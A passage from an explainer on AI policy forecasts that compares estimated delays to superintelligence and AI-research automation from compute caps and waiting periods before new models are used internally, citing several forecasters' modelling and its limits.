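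Lifland also estimated the effect of a waiting period between training a new model and using it for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and his company is trying a 14-day wait.

| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |
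| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

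A waiting period restricts the quality of AI labour without reducing the number of chips. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The delay can still exceed the wait, since slower research also postpones the next model. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result is fairly close to Lifland's figures but isn't independent support for them, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

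In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the group think that a cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period has more long-term benefits. They slightly prefer the cap but say they could easily change their minds. Larsen and Dean are also not very confident in any detail of their own proposal.

All these delays follow from assumptions about how labour, experiments and training combine, and those assumptions rest on much the same public data that other forecasters use. Anthropic's decision will not test them, because the dates on which models reach a given capability are uncertain by weeks or months, so nobody could detect a three-day delay.
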